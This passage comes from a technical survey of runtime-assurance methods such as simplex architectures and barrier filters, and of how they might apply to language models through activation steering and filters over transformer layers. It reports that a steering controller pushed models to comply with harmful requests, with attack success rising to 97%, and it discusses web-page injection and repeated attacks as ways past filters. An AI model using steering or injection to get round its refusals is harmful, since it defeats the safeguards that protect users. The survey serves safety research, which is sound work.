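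Hobbs and colleagues simulated a simplex system and barrier filters on an object accelerating towards an obstacle. Both kept the object from hitting the obstacle and allowed it a similar range of positions and speeds. The barrier filters intervened more gradually and were slightly more cautious. A simplex system can switch rapidly between the untrusted controller and the backup near the edge of the recoverable set, which wears out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. Designers can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until the system meets a separate release condition.

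A simplex system does not need derivatives, and the input does not have to enter the dynamics linearly, because the decision module only runs a model forward and checks where the state ends up. A barrier filter with an explicit formula for its safe set, however, needs no backup controller. Some filters combine the two approaches by simulating the backup controller to find out which states are recoverable, then using a barrier inequality to adjust the input smoothly.

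### Checking a plan instead of verifying the backup

In the original design, engineers must prove beforehand that the backup works from every state in the recoverable set. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that there is no direct way to construct such a backup when the dynamics or constraints are nonlinear. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical processes.) Their design doesn't require this proof, because the decision module checks each of the backup's plans before relying on it. The backup can therefore be a neural network, and may even be wrong.

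In each control period, the system goes through four steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup extends it into a plan, a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is *permanently safe*, the module stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
4. The machine executes the first command of the stored plan, and the rest becomes the stored plan for the next period.

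A plan is permanently safe if, under any disturbance within the assumed limits, the system obeys its constraints while it follows the plan and forever afterwards as it repeats the last command. For example, a car can pull over, stop and stay parked.

The theorem guarantees that the system never violates its constraints if it starts with a permanently safe plan and the decision module accepts only permanently safe plans. This holds whatever the advanced controller and the backup propose. The proof is again by induction. After the machine executes the first command of a permanently safe plan, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state. The module can replace it only with another permanently safe plan, so the system always has one stored. If the check takes too long, the machine follows the stored plan.

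A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one about when the advanced controller keeps control. It keeps control at every step if each of its commands leaves some safe continuation, the backup finds a permanently safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts all such plans. Few real planners are that reliable, so in practice the system will sometimes override harmless commands.

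*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, an extended version by Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, tests the design on simulated F-16s. The aircraft start evenly spaced around a circle, and the advanced controller sends each one straight to the opposite side, which would make them collide in the middle. The backup controller uses neural networks from a collision avoidance system designed for two aircraft. In the initial safe plan, every aircraft flies in clockwise circles forever.

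With three aircraft, the neural networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other. The black-box design, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, never let them get closer than 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft and 240 state variables, its smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet. With four aircraft, the neural networks alone were safe, but they kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. The black-box design let them get as close as 1,600 feet, so it changed their intended routes much less.

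A margin of half a foot is enough in a simulation when the decision module has the simulation's equations. The required distance would have to be larger for real aircraft, to allow for wind and measurement errors, and the study tested such errors only on simulated robots. Computing time may also be a limit. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft on a laptop, so one processor could simulate only about seven seconds ahead for all fifteen aircraft in the two seconds between commands.

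Keeping the robots safe can also stop them from completing their task. When 13 of them tried to cross a circle, a conflict between any two made the whole group fall back on its stored plan. The group kept switching between plans, and none of the robots reached its destination. Sheikhi and colleagues then let the decision module return one robot at a time to its stored plan until the combined plan passed the check. With this change, about 94% of the robots arrived.

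### Returning control and retraining

In early simplex systems, an advanced controller that proposed an unrecoverable command was disabled until a person turned it back on. The neural simplex architecture of Phan and colleagues retrains the advanced controller, a neural network, while it is disabled, then returns control to it automatically.

One example is a simulated rover that has to reach a target without getting within 0.2 metres of any obstacle. Its backup controller brakes to a stop, then looks for a safe direction. At the top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the backup takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The untrusted network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which stops the two controllers from constantly alternating.

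While the backup drives, the network keeps proposing commands, but they do not reach the motors. A simulator predicts where each command would have led, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have been unrecoverable. Phan and colleagues tested the network without the backup on 1,000 runs before and after about 71,000 such updates. The number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

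Without the penalty, a controller trained with a safety filter can still be dangerous when the filter is removed. Phan and colleagues showed this with a pendulum that has to balance upright. For some networks, they replaced each unrecoverable command during training with a safe one and had the network learn only from the replacement. These networks still proposed an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own unrecoverable commands never proposed one.

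The safety proof does not depend on retraining. The decision module applies the same test to the retrained network, so if retraining made the network worse, the module would take control away from it more often and the system would remain safe.

### A machine-checked proof for unspecified controllers

In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, NASA researchers Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) write the simplex argument in a form that a proof checker, the Prototype Verification System, can check. They describe both controllers as hybrid programs, a notation for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The advanced controller can remain largely unspecified, so it may be a learned one.

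Their rule uses a condition $M$ that the monitor tests at least once every $\tau$ seconds, and a handover condition $G$ that is sufficient for the backup to succeed. To prove that a system is always safe, an engineer has to prove three things:

- The system starts in a safe state in which $M$ or $G$ holds.
- From any safe state, the advanced controller keeps the system safe until the monitor notices that $M$ has failed, and $G$ holds at that point.
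- From any state in which $G$ holds, the backup keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

Slagel and colleagues apply the rule to a vehicle that starts at rest and must stop before it gets too close to a wall. If the vehicle has 100 metres available and can accelerate or brake by at most 4 metres per second every second, the handover condition is that it has covered at most 50 metres and is moving at no more than 20 metres per second. Full braking from that speed takes 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres, which is exactly the distance left at the 50-metre mark. The proof assumes nothing about the advanced controller except that its acceleration is positive and within the limit.

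Because the monitor samples at intervals, it has to switch before the halfway point. Slagel and colleagues report that working through the proof was crucial to discovering how much time may pass between samples. A designer who treated the monitor as instantaneous would have missed this requirement.

### What engineers still have to trust

The decision module must work correctly and on time. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the module or the backup. Some designs therefore put the untrusted controller on separate hardware. NASA's proof is about a mathematical description of the system, so it does not rule out errors in the software that implements it.

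As with a barrier filter, the sensors must be accurate to within a known error. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a failed navigation sensor could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore monitors its sensors and does not act when one it depends on has failed. This prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection.

A recovery must exist, and it must not do damage of its own. An artificial pancreas, another example from Phan and colleagues, can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove an overdose, so its decision module has to act before the overdose. It is less clear what a recovery would be for a language model. Auto GCAS must not start its manoeuvre during landing or aerial refuelling, and its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They feared that pilots would turn the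 system off after a single unnecessary fly-up. Based on tests with pilots, they decided that the system should wait until it has less than 1.5 seconds left to save the aircraft.

Finally, the model must predict the recovery accurately. Engineers can allow for bounded errors by computing every state the system might reach instead of a single path. Sheikhi and colleagues did this for seven simulated robots in about two milliseconds, but the range of possible states grew with each step because the stored plan did not correct for errors along the way. If an error exceeds the assumed bounds, the system can fail even when the decision module works perfectly. Suppose the diving aircraft's pull-up reduces the sink rate by only 30 metres per second every second instead of 40. It then needs 667 metres to level out instead of 500. The backup would still take over at 700 metres, and the aircraft would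 level out 33 metres above the ground.

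## Are the dynamics of a language model known?

The diving aircraft came within 33 metres of the ground because the engineers' model of its pull-up was wrong. The operator of a language model seems to be in a better position, because the weights and the program that runs them are the dynamics, and there is no separate formula that could be inaccurate. Whether this is enough for a proof depends on which system the proof is about and how many steps ahead it must cover.

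### Four ways to define the system

The same chatbot can be four different systems, depending on what counts as a step.

| One step is | State | Input | Disturbance | What the operator knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A layer | The latest token's hidden state after that layer | A vector added between layers | Errors in the filter's description of a layer, including whatever it leaves out about earlier tokens | Every layer exactly, for the present context |
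| A token, seen from inside | The cache for all tokens so far, and the latest token | Edits to hidden states | The random draw of the token | The exact probability of each draw, but not its result |
| A token, seen as text | The text so far | Forbidding or imposing a token | The random draw of the token | The same, as long as nobody edits hidden states |
| A dialogue turn | The conversation so far and, for an agent, the files, accounts and websites it can change | Replacing a reply or blocking a tool call | The user's next message, tool results, and all the draws within a reply | The model's own part only, and that mostly by sampling |

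The lower rows are closer to what reaches other people, but the operator can compute less about the next step. In the first row, a proof also covers very little time. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so a proof that its hidden state stays in a safe set from the first layer to the last covers 32 steps. The model then draws a token and starts again from that token's input vector. A simpler equation sets the next hidden state equal to the present one plus the filter's correction. This is exact at the moment of the edit, but it leaves out everything the model does afterwards.

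One condition of the barrier theorem is that the filter must act often enough, which is easy to meet for a language model's text. The text doesn't change between tokens, so a discrete-time proof that covers every token covers every change to the text. (Theorems that treat a model's depth as continuous time must still be shown to hold for separate layers.) A filter that checks whole turns also acts soon enough if the software holds each reply back until the filter has checked it, but it acts too late if the user sees the words as the model generates them. The condition is harder to meet for an agent's surroundings, which can change between tokens. For example, if a tool call starts a program that deletes files, the program keeps running while the model writes its next token.

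### Why one hidden state is not enough

The latest token's hidden state at a single layer is not a full state, because the layers above it also read the cache. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write a layer as

$$x_i(k+1) = f_i^{(k)}\big(x(k)\big)$$

where $x_i(k)$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $k$, and $x(k)$ without an index holds the hidden states of all the tokens. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, keep only the last token's hidden state $z$, so that the number of variables stays fixed:

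$$z_{k+1} = \phi_k(z_k) + u_k$$

$u_k$ is the vector that the controller adds. For one token in one context, this loses no information, because the cached keys and values are constants inside $\phi_k$. But $\phi_k$ is a different function for a different prompt or for the next token.

Suppose two conversations give their latest token the same hidden state at layer 10. Layer 11 then reads a different cache in each conversation, so the hidden states differ from there on. A filter that looks only at the hidden state at layer 10 therefore lacks information it needs to predict the later hidden states. The next token's hidden state also depends on which token the program draws, which no hidden state determines in advance.

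The full state is far larger than a single hidden state. In Llama 3 8B, a hidden state has 4,096 components, while the key-value cache holds 65,536 numbers for every token, or about 65 million after 1,000 tokens.

If nobody edits the hidden states, the text alone is a complete description of the state, and a much shorter one than the cache, because the model computes the cache only from the text. Activation steering edits the hidden states, which changes the keys and values that enter the cache. Two conversations with the same words can then have different caches, and therefore different probabilities for the next token, so the state has to include the cache itself or a record of every edit.

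The software that runs a model sometimes deletes a cache to free memory and later recomputes it from the text. Unless the filter repeats its earlier edits during the recomputation, the model continues from a state that no filter has checked.

Some language models avoid the growing cache. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, study Mamba models, which carry a state of fixed size from token to token:

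$$s_k = A_k s_{k-1} + B_k x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the input from the latest token, and the matrices also depend on that input, which lets the model keep some information and drop the rest. An edit to $s_k$ becomes part of the state, so it needs no separate record. Control theory was made for equations of this form. Mabrok and Zafari use the matrices to compute how strongly each token influences all later outputs, and they find a strong bias towards recent tokens. An early correction might therefore fade. The model samples the next token as randomly as a transformer does.

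### Computing one step and predicting many

An operator who has the weights can compute any single step exactly, apart from rounding error. The operator can also test an edit before making it, by running the remaining layers with the edit and checking the resulting probabilities. For any next token, a filter can therefore check the discrete-time barrier inequality $h(x_{k+1}) \ge \gamma\,h(x_k)$ on the real model instead of an approximation. Few robots have a simulator this accurate. A company that rents a model through a provider's interface usually has neither the weights nor the hidden states, so it can't run these computations.

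Predicting many steps is much harder than predicting one. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{51}$ possible continuations of only ten tokens. Even if just two tokens were plausible at each step, there would be about $10^{30}$ plausible answers of 100 tokens. A simplex system's decision module and a barrier built from an evasive manoeuvre both depend on predicting the whole recovery. If a language model generates its own recovery, the operator can sample a few hundred continuations and count the bad ones, but this only estimates how often the recovery fails, and the safety proof requires certainty that it won't.

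A user's next message and the results of a web search enter the same context as the model's own words, but the model's weights do not determine them. In control terms, they are disturbances. Tests on wet and icy roads let an engineer put a limit on how slippery a road gets, but the only firm limit on a message is the length of the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can process at once. Within that length, a user can write anything. The worst case is therefore the most effective attack that fits into the window, and nobody knows what that attack is.

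Disturbances to a language model can also be deliberate, because an attacker can search for the model's weaknesses, whereas a gust of wind exposes an autopilot's weakness only by chance. The attacker doesn't have to be the user, since anyone can put instructions for AI agents on a web page that an agent may read.

### How large a system can a proof handle?

If an operator chooses one of the four systems and uses a trained neural network as its barrier, proving the barrier requires showing that the network satisfies the barrier inequality at every safe state, not only at the sampled ones.

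In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) divide the state space into small regions. In each region, they bound the network, its gradient and the dynamics above and below with linear functions. If even the pessimistic bounds satisfy the inequality, the network satisfies it throughout the region. If even the optimistic bounds violate it somewhere, the network is not a barrier. When the bounds are too loose to decide, the program splits the region in two and checks each half.

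The method is a large improvement on earlier tools. On two test problems it took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal, a general-purpose solver, took 635 and 1,820 seconds. The method proved all six networks in the comparison valid, and the largest had three layers of 128, 256 and 128 units. But the systems had only two to four state variables. The slowest proof took 36 minutes and went through about three million regions, though it ran on an old consumer graphics card.

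*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines the training and the proof of a barrier certificate, which is a function that proves a system is safe without a filter choosing its inputs. The method passes whole sets of states through the network, rather than individual states, and penalises the worst value that each set could produce. Once the total penalty reaches zero, the certificate is valid and needs no separate check. Kranzlmüller and colleagues report that the method scales well with the number of state variables. However, it needs bounds on the dynamics over each set, which are easy to get from a short equation and much harder to get from a transformer.

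*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, November 2026) reports certificates for the largest systems, a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. The oscillator network has more than three times as many state variables as a hidden state in Llama 3 8B has dimensions. The method needs a simulator of the system but not its equations, and an operator who has a language model's weights has a simulator of that model.

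It works because the systems are *monotone*, meaning that raising any component of the state or the input never lowers any component of the next state. In a monotone traffic model, for example, adding cars now never reduces the number of cars later. Raising any component of an unsafe state must also leave it unsafe. Under these conditions, checking the edges of a finite number of regions is enough, and the number of simulator runs can grow in proportion to the number of variables instead of exponentially.

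A transformer is not monotone. Its weights have both signs, so raising one component of a hidden state will usually lower some others. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone system by separating the influences that push a variable up from those that push it down. This may eventually make language models tractable, but the bounds could easily become too loose to be useful after dozens of layers. The test problems were traffic, oscillators, power grids, populations and ribosomes. None of the three methods has handled anything close to a cache of 65 million numbers.

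### Are the layers nearly linear?

If the exact dynamics are too complicated for a proof, a simpler description that is nearly right might do. Skifstad and colleagues argue that transformer layers are close to linear around the hidden states that real prompts produce. For a small change $\delta$ to a reference state $\bar z_k$,

$$\phi_k(\bar z_k + \delta) \approx \phi_k(\bar z_k) + A_k\,\delta$$

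where the matrix $A_k$, called the Jacobian, lists how strongly each output component responds to each input component. Any smooth function looks linear if the change is small enough. What matters for a controller is whether the same matrix also works for other prompts, because computing a new one for every token would be far too slow.

To test this, they computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma 2 2B, each for a different prompt, and compared them in pairs. Their score measures how well the strongest directions of two matrices line up, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. For unrelated prompts, it reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts on a single subject, clouds, the scores were more even, with about 0.5 in the middle layers. Qwen 2.5 3B and two Llama models showed similar patterns.

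These scores are well above those of random matrices, but 0.5 is far from 1, and the score measures only the strongest directions. The scores support using one fixed matrix per layer as an approximation, but they do not bound its error.

The approximation allowed Skifstad and colleagues to use the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a method from 1960 that minimises the squared distance from a target plus the squared size of the inputs, added up over all steps. Their version, Activation-LQR, first finds a direction $v_k$ at each layer, for example the difference between the average hidden states for harmless and toxic prompts. It then steers the hidden state's component along that direction towards a target $\beta_k^*$:

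$$u_k = \left(\beta_k^* - v_k^{\top} z_k\right) K_k v_k$$

The program computes the matrix $K_k$ once, in advance, taking into account how the later layers will pass on the push. The term in brackets is the feedback. It uses the hidden state of the actual conversation, so the push weakens as the state approaches the target.

The method works well for steering. In a test run five times on 1,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for provoking offensive text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to 0.2% for Gemma 2 2B, from 5.1% to 0.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 5.6% to 1.1% for Llama 3.1 70B. On questions that invite common misconceptions, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 55 to 85 for Qwen 2.5 32B.

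The controllers had drawbacks. That last model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 83% to 75%. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the toxicity controller made the text much less natural, with perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the words are according to a second model) rising from 9 to 22. Llama 3 8B slowed from 47 to 34 tokens per second.

The controller can also push a model towards harmful answers. The experimenters used it to steer Qwen 2.5 14B towards compliance and tested 104 harmful requests. The attack success rate rose from 2% to 69% when they edited only the last token's hidden state, and to 97% when they edited every token's. For Gemma 2 9B, the two methods reached 14% and 77%. The gap between the two methods fits the argument about the cache, because editing only the last token leaves the earlier tokens' keys and values unchanged.

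Skifstad and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the hidden state can stray from its reference path. If $d_k$ is the size of the deviation at layer $k$, then

$$d_k \le a_{k,1}\,d_1 + \sum_{i<k} a_{k,i+1}\left(m_i + \tfrac{1}{2}L_i\,d_i^2\right)$$

The factor $a_{k,i}$ is the most that the controlled layers can magnify a deviation from layer $i$ to layer $k$. The term $m_i$ is needed because the reference path consists of averages, which no real prompt follows exactly, and $L_i$ measures how strongly layer $i$ curves away from its linear approximation. If the controlled layers shrink deviations quickly enough, early errors die out.

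$L_i$ is difficult to determine because a guarantee needs the strongest curvature anywhere the hidden state might go. Skifstad and colleagues used the largest value in a sample of runs, and the resulting bound held at every layer in ten test runs on Gemma 2 2B. When they tried jailbreak prompts, and Japanese prompts with a reference path from computer code, the linear approximation got worse and the bound looser, although the controller still tracked its target. This makes the bound less useful for prompts where an operator would particularly need it. The bound also covers only one pass through the layers. Skifstad and colleagues leave random token sampling to an extension that would treat it as a disturbance.

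### Feedback without a model

Nguyen and colleagues do without Jacobians. They use PID control, a simple kind of feedback that is common in industry. Let $r_k$ be the difference at layer $k$ between the average hidden states for desired and undesired prompts. With three fixed numbers $P$, $I$ and $D$, called gains, the steering vector is

$$u_k = P\,r_k + I\,(r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{k-1}) + D\,(r_k - r_{k-1})$$

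The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error accumulated over earlier layers, and the third to how fast the error is changing. According to Nguyen and colleagues, ordinary activation steering uses only the first term, so some error remains whenever something keeps pushing against the correction. Similarly, a cruise control that responds only to the present error settles below the set speed on a long climb. The second term corrects this but tends to overshoot, and the third reduces the overshoot. All three effects appeared in a randomly initialised model with 150 layers.

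The method reduced toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts from 5.8% to 0.7% for Llama 3 8B. But it uses feedback only while computing the steering vectors from example prompts. The vectors are fixed before a user types anything, so Skifstad and colleagues describe the method as effectively open-loop.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the average error stays within a limit that depends on the size of the disturbances, provided the three gains are suitable and the layers do not amplify errors too much. Proving stability therefore requires some knowledge of the dynamics, even for a controller that does not use a model.

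Stability around a target differs from invariance of a safe set. Suppose a score has to stay at or above zero, and a controller steers it towards 2. The score might go from 5 to 1, then to −0.5, then to 1.5, and settle at 2. That controller is stable, but the system was unsafe when the score was −0.5. Conversely, a score that keeps moving between 0.1 and 10 never settles, yet the system is always safe. An average error of zero also doesn't show that the score for each prompt is near the target. If the errors for two prompts are +3 and −3, the average is zero but both scores are far from the target.

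A stability result can still prove safety if its bound is tight enough. For example, a score that always stays within 1.5 of its target of 2 never falls below 0.5. The tracking bound for Activation-LQR could prove safety this way if somebody established the curvature constants for every possible prompt.

### Designing for the worst case or for the odds

Control theorists have two standard answers to dynamics that they know only in part. A *robust* barrier function covers every disturbance $w$ in a set $W$ that the designer chose beforehand. At each safe state, some allowed input must give

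$$h\big(F(x,u,w)\big) \ge \gamma\,h(x) \quad \text{for all } w \in W$$

The proof of invariance is the same as before, since the inequality holds whichever disturbance occurs. If a disturbance can lower the next score by at most $e$, the filter can ignore the disturbance in its prediction and leave a margin instead:

$$h\big(F(x,u,0)\big) \ge \gamma\,h(x) + e$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $e = 0.2$, when the current score is 1, the filter has to aim for a next score of at least 0.7 instead of 0.5. At the boundary, where the score is 0, it has to aim for at least 0.2, so it must always be able to move the system back inside.

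This is a reasonable way to handle small errors in a linear approximation, once someone has found a value of $e$ that holds, but it does not work for users' messages. If the score runs from −1 to 1 and a single message can move it from one end to the other, then $e$ is 2, and the filter would have to aim for a score outside that range.

By a standard theorem that Alavi and colleagues restate, a system is safe against every disturbance in $W$ exactly when a robust barrier certificate exists for it. If even one message in $W$ leads to harmful output despite the filter, no certificate exists, and a cleverer design can't produce one. The designer can, however, change the system so that the filter acts after the message has arrived and the score covers only the model's own words. The message then no longer lowers the score directly, and the proof depends on whether a safe reply is always available.

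*Stochastic* barrier functions limit the chance of failure instead. Let $B$ be a risk score that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. Suppose that, from any safe state, the filter prevents the expected risk from rising by more than $c$ in a step:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[B(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k\right] \le B(x_k) + c$$

Then

$$P(\text{unsafe within } N \text{ steps}) \le B(x_0) + cN$$

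To see why, suppose each run stops as soon as it becomes unsafe, or after $N$ steps if it stays safe. The average risk at the end is at most $B(x_0) + cN$. Every run that became unsafe ends with a risk of at least 1, so the share of such runs is also at most $B(x_0) + cN$.

With a starting risk of 0.01 and $c = 0.0001$, the bound is 2% for 100 tokens and 11% for 1,000. For 10,000 tokens it is over 100%, so it is useless. The bound covers conversations of any length only if $c$ is zero.

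This theorem suits the random draw of tokens unusually well because the language model computes the probability of every token, so the expected risk is a weighted sum over the vocabulary. An engineer dealing with wind, by contrast, has to estimate how often a gust of a given strength occurs. The distribution of users' messages is also unknown. An operator could estimate it from past conversations, and the bound would then hold for users who behave like past ones.

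Small risks per step add up quickly in long texts. If each token fails independently with a probability of 0.001, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tokens is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 tokens is about 10%. To keep that chance below 1%, the failure rate per token has to be about one in 100,000 for 1,000 tokens, and about one in ten million for an agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task.

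Real failures are probably not independent. If they cluster, fewer conversations contain one. At the extreme, if a conversation fails at every token or at none, only 0.1% of conversations are affected. But an operator who doesn't know how failures cluster can only add up the chances for each token. Over 1,000 tokens at 0.1% each, the total is 100%, so every conversation could contain a failure. Attackers can also start again as often as they like. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

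## What has been proved about filtering the flow through a transformer's layers?

A pass through a transformer's layers is deterministic, and randomness enters only afterwards, when a program samples the next token. A filter that acts between layers can therefore aim for an ordinary barrier proof instead of a bound on probabilities. The most rigorous attempt is a filter by Silvestre and colleagues that steers only the first token, which Singh and colleagues extended in October 2026. Both groups treat the transformer's depth as continuous time and prove theorems about the resulting equations, but neither ran its filter on a trained language model.

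### The transformer as a controlled flow

In the transformer that Silvestre and colleagues describe, each layer ends by rescaling every token's hidden state to a fixed size. The hidden states of that size form an ellipsoid, which is a stretched sphere. The state of the system is therefore a list of points on the ellipsoid, $y_1$ to $y_n$, one for each token. If there are many layers and each moves the points only slightly, the jumps from layer to layer resemble a smooth flow:

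$$\dot y_1 = \Pi_1 u, \qquad \dot y_i = \Pi_i\big(A_i(t,y) + F(t,y_i)\big) \quad \text{for } i = 2,\dots,n$$

Here $t$ is the depth, $A_i$ is what token $i$ receives through attention, and $F$ is the feed-forward part, which earlier models of this kind left out. $\Pi_i$ removes the component of a movement that would take the point off the ellipsoid.

The filter sets $u$, the velocity of the first token, and the other tokens follow the model's own equations. The first token can be an extra one added in front of the prompt. Unlike the fixed prefix that some existing methods add to keep a model from writing toxic text, this token moves during the forward pass.

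The first token is a natural choice because every later token can attend to it. In *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) review how its influence grows with depth. In a simplified model without feed-forward parts, where attention passes hidden states on unchanged, the hidden states of all tokens converge to that of the first token from almost every starting point. The researchers found a similar effect when they sent a sentence through GPT-2 XL repeatedly, using each output as the next input. After four passes, every position contained "The". But a deployed model makes only one pass per token, so the filter has to influence the last token well before the tokens converge.

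### From the first token to the toxicity score

Let $s(y_n)$ be a classifier's toxicity score for the text so far plus the next token that the last hidden state predicts, and let $\theta$ be the highest score allowed. The constraint function is

$$h = \theta - s(y_n)$$

This depends only on the last token, so it changes at the rate $-\nabla s(y_n)\cdot\dot y_n$. The last token's velocity depends on where the first token is but not on how fast it is moving, so $u$ does not appear. The relative degree is therefore two, as with the braking car, and the filter works with the second score $h_1 = \dot h + c\,h$, which changes at the rate

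$$\dot h_1 = (\text{terms without } u) - \nabla s(y_n)\, M\, \Pi_1 u$$

The matrix $M$ describes how a small movement of the first token changes the last token's velocity. If the coefficient of $u$ is not zero, a large enough input can give $\dot h_1$ any value, so the filter can always satisfy the barrier inequality.

For a single attention head, the matrix is

$$M = a\,\Pi_n U\left[\,I + (y_1 - \bar y)\,y_n^{\top} P\,\right]$$

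where $a$ is the attention that the last token pays to the first, and $\bar y$ is the average of all tokens weighted by attention. The matrix $P$ determines who attends to whom, and $U$ determines what they pass on. Moving the first token changes what it passes on, which is the term with $I$, and how much attention it attracts, which is the other term. With several heads, their contributions add up.

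Silvestre and colleagues prove that, at any given state, the first token can push the last one in every direction along the ellipsoid for almost every choice of $P$ and $U$, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of all matrices. The main step of the proof concerns the determinant of the matrix without $\Pi_n$, which is an analytic function of the entries of $P$ and $U$. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. The determinant is not zero everywhere, because when $P$ is zero and $U$ is the identity, every token gets equal attention and the matrix is a nonzero multiple of the identity.

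Silvestre and colleagues conclude that nearly any toxicity classifier yields a barrier. The classifier must be twice differentiable, and its gradient must not vanish at or beyond the edge of the safe set, because a filter cannot lower a score that does not respond to small changes in its input. The gradient may be zero deep inside the safe set. If the pass starts with $h$ and $h_1$ both non-negative and the filter always satisfies the inequality, the score stays below the threshold at every depth. Silvestre and colleagues leave the design of the controller to others.

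### Almost every model, but not at every state

The theorem about directions describes which weights fail at one fixed state, but a trained model has fixed weights and passes through many states. Suppose a model had a single weight $w$ and a single state variable $x$, and the filter lost its influence whenever $w = x$. Only one weight would fail at each state, which is a set of zero length, yet every model would fail at some state. Singh and colleagues make the same point about the theorem and require checking the actual weights over the region where the filter will operate.

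The first token must lose its influence at some state. With all the other tokens held still, there is a position on the ellipsoid where the first token raises $h$ fastest, because the ellipsoid is closed and bounded. A small movement from that position doesn't change the rate to first order, so the coefficient of $u$ is zero. If any position of the first token is inside the safe set, this one is too, because moving there leaves $h$ unchanged and cannot decrease $h_1$. The barrier theorem of Silvestre and colleagues requires the first token to be able to push in every direction at every state in the safe set, and no choice of weights can meet that requirement.

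The simplest case is two tokens on a circle that attend equally to themselves and each other. The first token turns the last one at the rate $\tfrac12 \sin\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between them. This pull is strongest at 90 degrees, where it reaches 0.5. If the feed-forward part turns the last token towards the toxic region at a rate of 0.6, the last token keeps moving that way at 0.1 or faster wherever the first token goes. An unlimited input lets the filter move the first token at any speed but does not strengthen the pull, so in a deep enough network of this kind the score will cross the threshold. The score would still cross it if the attention matrices were slightly different, so the failures are not confined to a set of zero volume.

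The same example shows a problem with Singh and colleagues' proposed check that the determinant is not zero. At 90 degrees the matrix is half the identity, so it passes. But the first token can only move directly towards or away from the last token's position, and the rescaling removes that movement. As a second safeguard, their algorithm checks the coefficient of $u$ itself while it runs, and reports that there is no certificate if the coefficient is zero and the inequality fails.

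Real attention matrices may also be exceptions to a theorem about almost every matrix. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues define each head's matrices as products of thinner ones, so they have low rank. Low-rank matrices have zero volume among all matrices, so a theorem that holds for almost every matrix may not hold for them. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the first token affects later tokens at each layer only through 2,048 cached numbers, so at any one layer it cannot push a hidden state with 4,096 components in every direction. A filter only needs to influence the toxicity score, which is a single direction, and it may well be able to do so at most states, but someone would have to show this for the particular model and classifier.

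Steering more tokens would give a filter more influence. *Mean-field Token Steering* (2026) derives the least effort needed to move a population of tokens from one distribution to another by a given depth. This goal fixes the tokens' final distribution but, unlike a barrier, does not require the tokens to stay in a safe set on the way.

### Keeping a distance from the threshold

To keep the score from creeping up to the threshold, Singh and colleagues fix a margin $\varepsilon$ that $h$ must never fall below, and a larger target clearance $h_c$ to which the filter should return it. They use a *barrier Lyapunov function*, a penalty that grows without limit as the margin gets close. One of their two versions is

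$$V(h) = \ln\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon}$$

The filter has to ensure that

$$\dot V \le -\beta\,\big(V(h) - V(h_c)\big)$$

for a positive constant $\beta$. If the penalty is above its target value, the excess then shrinks exponentially. If it is below, it can rise towards the target but not past it. The penalty therefore never exceeds the larger of its starting value and its target value. Since a smaller $h$ means a larger penalty, this gives the *clearance floor*:

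$$h(t) \ge \min\{h(0),\, h_c\}$$

In their simulation, $\theta = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $h_c = 0.3$ and $\beta = 2$. A pass that starts at $h = 0.45$ never falls below 0.3, and one that starts at 0.25 never falls below 0.25. At $h = 0.4$, the rule lets $h$ fall at a rate of up to 0.28. At 0.3, $h$ must not fall, and at 0.2 it must rise at a rate of at least 0.12.

The filter cannot set this rate directly because of the relative degree, so it enforces the rule through $h_1$. The guarantee therefore also depends on how the pass begins. A pass that starts at 0.2 must already be improving at a rate of 0.12. Singh and colleagues note that an operator can check this beforehand, but do not say what to do with a prompt that fails the check.

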